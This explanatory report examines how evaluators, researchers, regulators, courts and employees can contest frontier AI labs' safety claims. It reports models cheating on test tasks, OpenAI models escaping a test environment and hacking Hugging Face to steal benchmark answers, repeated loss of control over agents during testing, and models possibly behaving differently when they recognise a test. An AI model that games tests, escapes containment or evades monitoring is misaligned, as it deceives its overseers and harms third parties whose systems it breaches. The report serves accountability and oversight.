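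Anthropic gave up its power to block METR from publishing its findings on safety, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can still require redactions, which it describes as narrow. It gives less access and more limited rights to publish to its other evaluators, which include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

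OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

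Both companies can therefore remove evidence from a report, but OpenAI's terms also let it request a delay. An assessor can refuse, but may find that hard if it wants continued access. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after ten weeks. At that pace, even a two-month delay could leave a report describing a model that most users have already stopped using.

The agreed scope also limits what OpenAI's assessors can contest. If the scope covers deception but excludes security, for example, a favourable report doesn't cover whether someone could steal the model. A reader therefore needs to know what the assessor could examine as well as what it found.

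Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals.

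Reuters reported that the safeguards under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work. Staff might be less frank in an interview with a company observer present. Another proposal would bar embedded evaluators from working at two labs at once. This could protect secrets, but it would also make it harder for one person to notice that two labs had given different answers to the same question.

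Neither arrangement gives outsiders a right of access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose the assessors, and although government agreements now call for outside auditors, a campaign group cannot require a lab to let an evaluator investigate the group's complaint. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It still depended on Anthropic for access, which it needs because its work is evaluating frontier models.

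Better access also does little to help outside researchers test a vague claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Even for assessors working inside a lab, there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

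### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR's autumn work at Anthropic led to a public disagreement on November 5, 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's August report, which assessed the models the company had on July 15. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

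Anthropic expressed more doubt in its private report than in its public one. In the public version, it said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely too high than too low, and then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

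The public wording was defensible if the best estimate was below 2, but readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold. Embedded access exposed this difference between what the lab told the public and what it told its evaluator.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said it would not be surprised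 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the measurement. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval includes 2, so even extensive access did not settle whether the pace of progress had doubled. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than rivals' models.

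METR also had to judge how much of the speed-up was due to AI, which matters under Anthropic's policy. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. These estimates are for October, so they cannot show that Anthropic's statement about its July models was false.

Readers could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

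These redactions had a narrow purpose but removed a great deal. METR describes Anthropic's right as covering any non-public information in the post. In the spring, Anthropic had a general veto over METR's review of the February report but made no redactions. The public account was no fuller after Anthropic lost that veto, probably in part because the embedded team had seen more sensitive material. Reuters quoted a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that information a lab regards as a trade secret may also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

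Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, soon asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic declined on December 4, citing commercial sensitivity. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold the assessment from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by December 11.

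According to the letter, Anthropic also broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious. This outcome is useful because the public now has an outside estimate and knows that the private report was less certain. But it falls short of a withdrawal, and neither METR's review nor Byrne's letter reports that Anthropic changed the sentence in its August report. The gpt-oss review had a more concrete effect, perhaps because the outsiders criticized the work while OpenAI was still doing it and had no published conclusion to defend.

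### Gray Swan's tests

Researchers can also produce evidence about released models without asking a lab to commission it. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One set measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks, across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) showed large differences between models:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
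|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Such results can challenge a claim that a model reliably follows instructions or behaves honestly when nobody is checking. Gray Swan gives every model the same scenarios, so its results can also be compared across models. System cards rarely allow this because each lab designs its own scenarios. A safety claim has to name a particular model because, as the gap between Google's two models shows, evidence about one model may reveal little about another from the same company.

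An average over 25 scenarios can still mislead. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model has a specific fault that its developer might fix, while the second has a more general tendency to cheat. A lab responding to the result and a critic citing it both need the figures for each scenario.

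Gray Swan chose the scenarios and decided what counted as cheating. A lab could reasonably object that the scenarios are unlike its customers' work, or that a different setup would have produced less cheating. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Cheating on a task is very different from causing a catastrophe, so even a rate of 62.8% does not refute a claim that the remaining risk of catastrophe is low, though it weakens any argument for that claim that depends on the model doing what its users intend.

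Gray Swan also has a stake in the results, since it sells security services for AI and has tested models in partnership with labs that now appear in its tracker. Its figures may still be correct, but this stake is a reason for other teams to repeat the tests.

### Reporting a flaw without being sued or banned

In coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, a researcher who finds a fault reports it to the company privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. This protects users from people who would exploit the flaw, but it can also leave a false safety claim uncorrected in the meantime. One solution is to announce that a safeguard failed while withholding the details that would help someone repeat the failure.

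AI flaws do not always fit procedures designed for software bugs. A model may give a dangerous answer on one attempt and refuse on the next, so a useful report has to state how often the failure occurs and under which settings. A fix can also be hard to judge, because a slightly different request may still work after a lab blocks the exact one in the report. Several labs' models may share the same weakness, so a private report to one company can leave users of the others exposed.

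*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes three changes. Researchers would use a standard form for flaw reports and follow agreed rules for testing. Labs would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not only security bugs, and would protect the people who submit them. A shared system would pass reports to every organisation that might be affected. For someone contesting a safety claim, the standard form would be especially useful because it would create a dated record that the lab could not easily dismiss as vague.

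Researchers need protection because safety testing can look like misuse. To find out whether a model will help with something dangerous, a researcher has to ask it for help, which usually breaks the terms of use. The lab's automated systems may ban the account before anyone learns what the requests were for. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that fear of bans and lawsuits discouraged independent research. They also considered the labs' own researcher access programmes a poor substitute, because the companies choose who takes part.

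They proposed that labs offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. It would have two parts:

- a legal safe harbour, in which the lab promises not to take legal action over good-faith safety research
- a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts, for example by letting trusted outside organisations vet them or by giving them a fair appeal against suspension.

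A researcher needs both a promise that the lab won't sue and a way to restore a suspended account, because either a lawsuit or a suspension could stop a study. The strongest objection to these protections is that criminals could pose as researchers. Vetting by universities or other outside bodies would reduce this risk, but it would also exclude some capable people who have no institution behind them.

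OpenAI widened its legal promise in 2024 to include academic research on model safety, after seeing a draft of that year's safe harbour proposal. This is the clearest early example of a lab extending protection beyond ordinary security bugs. The proposal is too old to show which labs offer equivalent protection in December 2026, and a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, is not sufficient evidence that a lab does. Its rules may cover a stolen password but exclude harmful answers from the model. They may also prohibit publication, or protect researchers from lawsuits but still let the lab ban their accounts. A safe harbour for contesting safety claims would have to cover the model's behaviour and allow researchers to publish.

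### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

A promise to protect good-faith research leads to arguments about what good faith means. In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

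According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Both could be partly right, since a company's programme can forbid conduct that some security researchers consider acceptable.

Anthropic had good reason to set limits. The intrusion exposed information about customers who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and a company cannot let people enter its systems just because they call it research. But Anthropic also wrote the rules, could withdraw protection, and had an interest in the finding seeming less serious. Cathedral had an interest too, because a dramatic breach is good publicity for a security startup.

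The finding concerned Anthropic's business systems, so it did not refute any claim about what Claude can do. It is more relevant to claims about security, which matter because someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the lab's safeguards. Even on security the evidence is limited, because the agents got into some systems but Anthropic says they did not reach the weights. An independent body could have examined the access records and decided separately whether Cathedral broke the rules and whether its finding was sound. A researcher can break a rule and still be right about a weakness, but a company that decides both questions itself can use the breach to discredit the finding.

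## Which regulators and courts can hear a complaint that a safety claim is false?

In its dispute with Cathedral, Anthropic wrote the rules and judged whether Cathedral had broken them. A regulator or court can make that kind of decision instead of the lab, and can often compel the lab to hand over records that outside critics would not otherwise see. But getting a case before one is difficult, because under most of the laws that apply to safety claims, anyone may report a suspected violation but a public official decides whether to pursue it. By early December 2026, no regulator or court had publicly ruled on whether a frontier lab's claim about catastrophic risk was false.

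### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, deals with safety claims more directly than any other US law in force. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card.

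A lab breaks the law if it:

- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk
- makes such a statement about whether it follows its framework
- fails to follow its framework, whatever it has said in public.

The law excuses a false statement if the lab made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerely believing an unreasonable claim is not enough. The exception covers only statements, so a court could penalise a lab for departing from its framework even if the lab had honestly misread its own rules.

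Many safety claims fall outside the law because of how it defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers only the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would not normally qualify.

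A lab can also legally loosen its framework. It must publish any material change within 30 days and give a justification, but the law sets no standard for the justification.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while the bill was under discussion.

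Under SB 53, the public's one formal channel is to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, so a misleading sentence in a system card is not an incident. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

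A lab that redacts a document it publishes under the law must describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. A critic who suspects that the redacted passage contradicts the published claim cannot read it, but the attorney general could later demand it.

### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a lab had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said this was the first launch the company was treating as High in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying it was "taking a precautionary approach".

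The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, objected within days, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had violated its own framework, which SB 53 had made binding.

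OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. According to OpenAI's tests and internal experts, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company said it was confident it complied with SB 53, but it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card published with the model.

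The critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

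OpenAI's explanation raises an unresolved legal question. If the statement in the system card only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI may have complied. If the statement added a new condition, it changed the framework, and SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the modified version with a justification. A judge would have to compare the two texts, which would not require access to the model. The separate dispute over the model's autonomy would require test records.

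The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, it had announced no action on the allegation. SB 53 gives The Midas Project no right to a decision, or even to know whether anyone investigated.

The group gained a second argument in July, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger unreleased model had broken out of a test environment. The models had then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan's July report, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asking where the safeguards were. That is a good question about the July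 models, but their behavior does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, had the same ability in February.

Johnston and others also thought the July models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because the threshold refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. California has required OpenAI to follow the framework since January, although the company wrote it voluntarily and Nolan's report describes it as voluntary.

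### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The attorney general moved faster on the Hugging Face attack. Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office sued on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites two laws much older than SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive. The other is the law of public nuisance, which concerns conduct that endangers or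 obstructs the community and does not depend on a false statement.

In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by claiming that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments they could not escape. The state says these claims were misleading because OpenAI did not follow its own policies and, weeks before the attack, missed signs that its agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

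The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for a penalty, but under the Unfair Competition Law a judge can order a company to change its conduct and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. A court decides how to count violations, so the total could be small or very large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because breaking another law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

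The subpoena produced information that no outside researcher had. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state says OpenAI refused to give details of all these incidents and supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Even an official with subpoena power may have to go to court to see the evidence.

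OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The court has not ruled on either side's account.

Bonta has additional influence over OpenAI alone, because it has a charitable foundation and his office oversees charities. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety when it restructured. A coalition of civil society groups has since written to him to question whether OpenAI is honouring its legal duties, according to the Economic Security Project. The letter concerns OpenAI's governance, not its test results,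 and the coalition cannot make Bonta act.

### Can a civil society group sue?

Four days before the state sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the company behind xAI's models, in the same San Francisco court. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and lists other incidents, including a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want the court to halt further development.

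Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private party, unlike the attorney general, can sue only if it has lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this test if it diverts staff time or other resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Money it spends on the lawsuit does not count. A group that had already spent months testing a model or warning the public about a misleading system card might therefore qualify.

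Private plaintiffs cannot collect the civil penalties, but they can ask a court to order a lab to stop the practice. They may also be able to use SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under that law, but its text also states that it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. A group could argue that a lab's failure to follow its framework is an unlawful practice, and ask a court to order the lab to comply. The lab would reply that the legislature intended only the attorney general to enforce SB 53. No court is known to have decided this question.

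This is the only US route by which a campaign group can make a public body respond, because once the group files, the judge must rule on the lab's motions. The judge may still find that the group lacks standing, and the court would then never consider whether the safety claim was true. If the case proceeds, the group can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which would help supply the evidence that critics of system cards lack.

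The remedy sought in the November suit may be too ambitious. A judge would have to be very confident to halt development at five companies under a general business law. A suit that asked a lab to correct one false sentence would be easier to decide and would contest a safety claim more directly.

### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Most US states have consumer protection laws that forbid deceptive statements, and several attorneys general are using them against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and, according to PPC Land, alleges among other things that OpenAI's advertised "always-on teen safety protections" did not live up to that description. Boone counts at least eight states that have sued over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

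These cases are about the everyday safety of a consumer product, and they are easier to bring than a case about catastrophic risk because there are advertisements to quote and users who say the product harmed them. With catastrophic risk, most of the evidence is about events that have not happened. The Hugging Face attack is an exception, and states responded to it quickly. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a multistate letter telling OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, puts the coalition at 15 states. Alabama then issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had violated the state's consumer protection laws, MLex (2026) reported.

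The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices anywhere in the country. It has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead people acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, but nobody can require it to investigate, and private parties cannot sue under its statute. A first deception usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company later violates the order.

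The FTC has acted on exaggerated claims about AI before. In 2025, it settled a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found the detector to be 53% accurate on general material. Workado advertised a figure that others could check, so its claim was far easier to disprove than Anthropic's claim that a model falls short of CB-2, the lab's loosely worded biology threshold.

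In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball refers to reports at the end of September that the FTC was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The FTC has published no finding from that investigation.

### Securities law

A lab that misleads its investors about safety may also break securities law. The main US rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to listed companies, such as Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, and to private companies that sell shares to investors.

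The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce the rule, and so can people who bought or sold the company's securities. Private investors have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, that they relied on it, and that it caused them a financial loss. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss. Investors also usually have to set out strong evidence of the company's state of mind before they can demand its internal documents. A researcher who owns no shares can only send the SEC a tip.

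Securities law covers a false safety claim only when the truth would have mattered to the company's value. A claim that a model has adequate cybersecurity safeguards might qualify if the discovery that it was false led to a lawsuit and a fall in the share price. An error in the sample size of a biology test probably would not, even if it undermined the safety conclusion. The SEC's early AI cases concerned companies that exaggerated their use of AI, and none decided whether a frontier model was safe.

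### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will add another state enforcer on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

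The attorney general of New York will be able to sue a developer that makes false statements or fails to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Outsiders will have no right to sue under the act. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. Critics could write to this office, and California has no similar specialised body, but the office will not have to decide anything in response.

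### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the heaviest penalties of the laws that apply specifically to frontier models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

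Article 89 gives "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, the right to complain. A company that sells a medical assistant built on Claude could file a complaint against Anthropic. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions that the developer allegedly broke, and explain why the company thinks the developer broke them. The company may include evidence from its own tests.

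Campaign groups and academics do not have this right. A group that released a small application built on the model might qualify as a downstream provider, but this is untested. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the national authorities that supervise AI products. Those authorities cannot enforce the rules for general-purpose models, but they can ask the Commission to do so.

Downstream providers may be reluctant to complain because they depend on the developer for access to the model, and a finding that it is unsafe could damage their own product. They have a commercial reason to care about failures that affect customers, but much less reason to spend money contesting a claim about sabotage or biological weapons.

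A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. An outside researcher could give evidence to the panel's members, who would decide whether to send an alert. This route suits catastrophic risk better than Article 89 does, because the panel does not have to be a customer or a victim.

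After a complaint or an alert, the Commission may demand documents, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act sets no deadline for a decision and gives the complainant no right to one.

Because a false sentence in a public system card does not by itself break these rules, the complainant has to connect it to a duty, for example by showing that the lab's evaluation was too weak to assess the risk. The Commission can, however, fine a lab solely for giving it incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request.

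Much of the detail is in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Labs that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others have to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, a lab writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, so an outsider may have to contest a public version of the argument while the Commission relies on a fuller one, as happened with METR and Anthropic's Risk Report.

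The Commission has not announced a decision on any complaint or alert about a frontier lab's safety claims. It has had its powers for only four months, so the lack of announced decisions is weak evidence of how it will use them.

### Has federal action displaced the state laws?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, called the order "outrageous" (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*).

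Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. On November 16, Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress but had not passed, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a bill passes, its wording will determine which state laws survive. It might remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave general deception laws in place, in which case California's suit against OpenAI could largely continue.

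Courts could also strike down a state law. xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj, xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Similar arguments could threaten the duty to publish a safety framework. They would be weaker against the ban on false statements, because the Constitution gives less protection to misleading commercial claims.

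### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), reports that AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Duball calls the arrangement a self-regulatory safety framework.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted a deadline of December 31, 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors. Until those standards exist, it will be hard to say what a favourable audit means.

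The reported terms include no way for outsiders to complain about a lab or its auditor, and no body to decide such complaints. An outsider who thinks an auditor has approved a false claim would have to write to the auditor or the company, or use one of the laws above.

The accord could still help a challenger under those laws. The FTC has often treated a company's broken public promise as deceptive, even when the promise was voluntary. If a lab tells its customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls when the auditor examined only part of them, the FTC or a state attorney general could bring a case.

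### The routes compared

As of early December 2026, no complaint about a frontier lab's claims on catastrophic risk had led to a public ruling through any of these routes. California's suit and the four groups' suit were both pending.

| Route | Who may use it | What they must show | Who decides | Penalty or remedy | Can an outsider force a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The attorney general; others can only inform him | A materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of the lab's framework | A California court | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
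| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | New York's attorney general | False statements or failure to report | A New York court | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| California Unfair Competition Law, public suit | The attorney general and some other public prosecutors | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | A California court | Court orders; up to $2,500 per violation | No |
| California Unfair Competition Law, private suit | Anyone who lost money or property through the practice | The same, plus the loss | A California court | Court orders and repayment | Yes, though the court may dismiss the case without judging the claim |
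| FTC | The FTC; anyone can send a complaint | A material statement or omission likely to mislead | The FTC or a federal court | Usually an order; fines for violating it | No |
| Securities law | The SEC, and investors who traded | A material false statement; investors must also show intent or recklessness, reliance and loss | Usually a federal court | Damages, penalties and court orders | Only investors who traded |
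| EU AI Act, complaint | Companies that build on the model | A breach of the developer's duties | The European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; limits on the model | No |
| EU AI Act, alert | The scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that the stricter rules apply | The European Commission | The same, if it finds a breach | No |
| White House accord | Nobody outside the arrangement | No stated test | No stated body | None stated | No |

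## What can employees do when they know a safety claim is wrong?

Employees can contest a safety claim with evidence that outsiders lack. They may have written the lab records whose contents outsiders usually have to guess when they complain to a regulator. But employees who contest a claim risk their jobs and sometimes much of their wealth, and the law protects them only if they report certain problems to certain people.

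### What employees can see

Employees may know about results that a lab left out of its system card. In the earlier example, a lab reported that its model had solved 7 of 20 dangerous tasks, below the 50% threshold. Suppose an engineer then repeated the test with better software tools, the model solved 11 of the 20 tasks, and the lab published only the first result. Nobody could discover the second result from the system card. Leaving it out would mean that the lab withheld evidence against its conclusion, although the result wouldn't prove that the model is above the threshold, because the 95% interval for 11 out of 20 is about 34% to 74%.

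Employees also know how much time they had for safety testing. Fortune (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. A system card can list every test from such a period without mentioning that the testers had to rush.

Insiders are also well placed to notice exceptions to a safety framework. Someone working with Anthropic's contractor traffic had a far better chance than any outsider of seeing that the biological-weapons filters were off. Employees also work with models that the lab has not released and may never describe in public. After the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model, members of Congress complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs.

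An employee can also be wrong. The engineer who got 11 out of 20 may not know that a colleague later found that the model's training data contained the answers to some of the tasks. Reporting the concern inside the company is often the quickest way to learn about such mistakes.

### Reporting a concern inside the lab

SB 53 requires the largest developers to give some employees an anonymous way to report concerns. These "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text published by FindLaw, they can report a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The lab must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except with any officer or director accused in the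 report. An employee's report should therefore reach the board even if a manager dismisses it.

An internal report does not normally breach a confidentiality agreement if the recipient is allowed to see the information. SB 53 also prohibits the lab from punishing a covered employee for reporting to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs "reasonable cause" for their belief to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the lab identified and punished them. Employees are also easier to identify if only a few people saw the test result.

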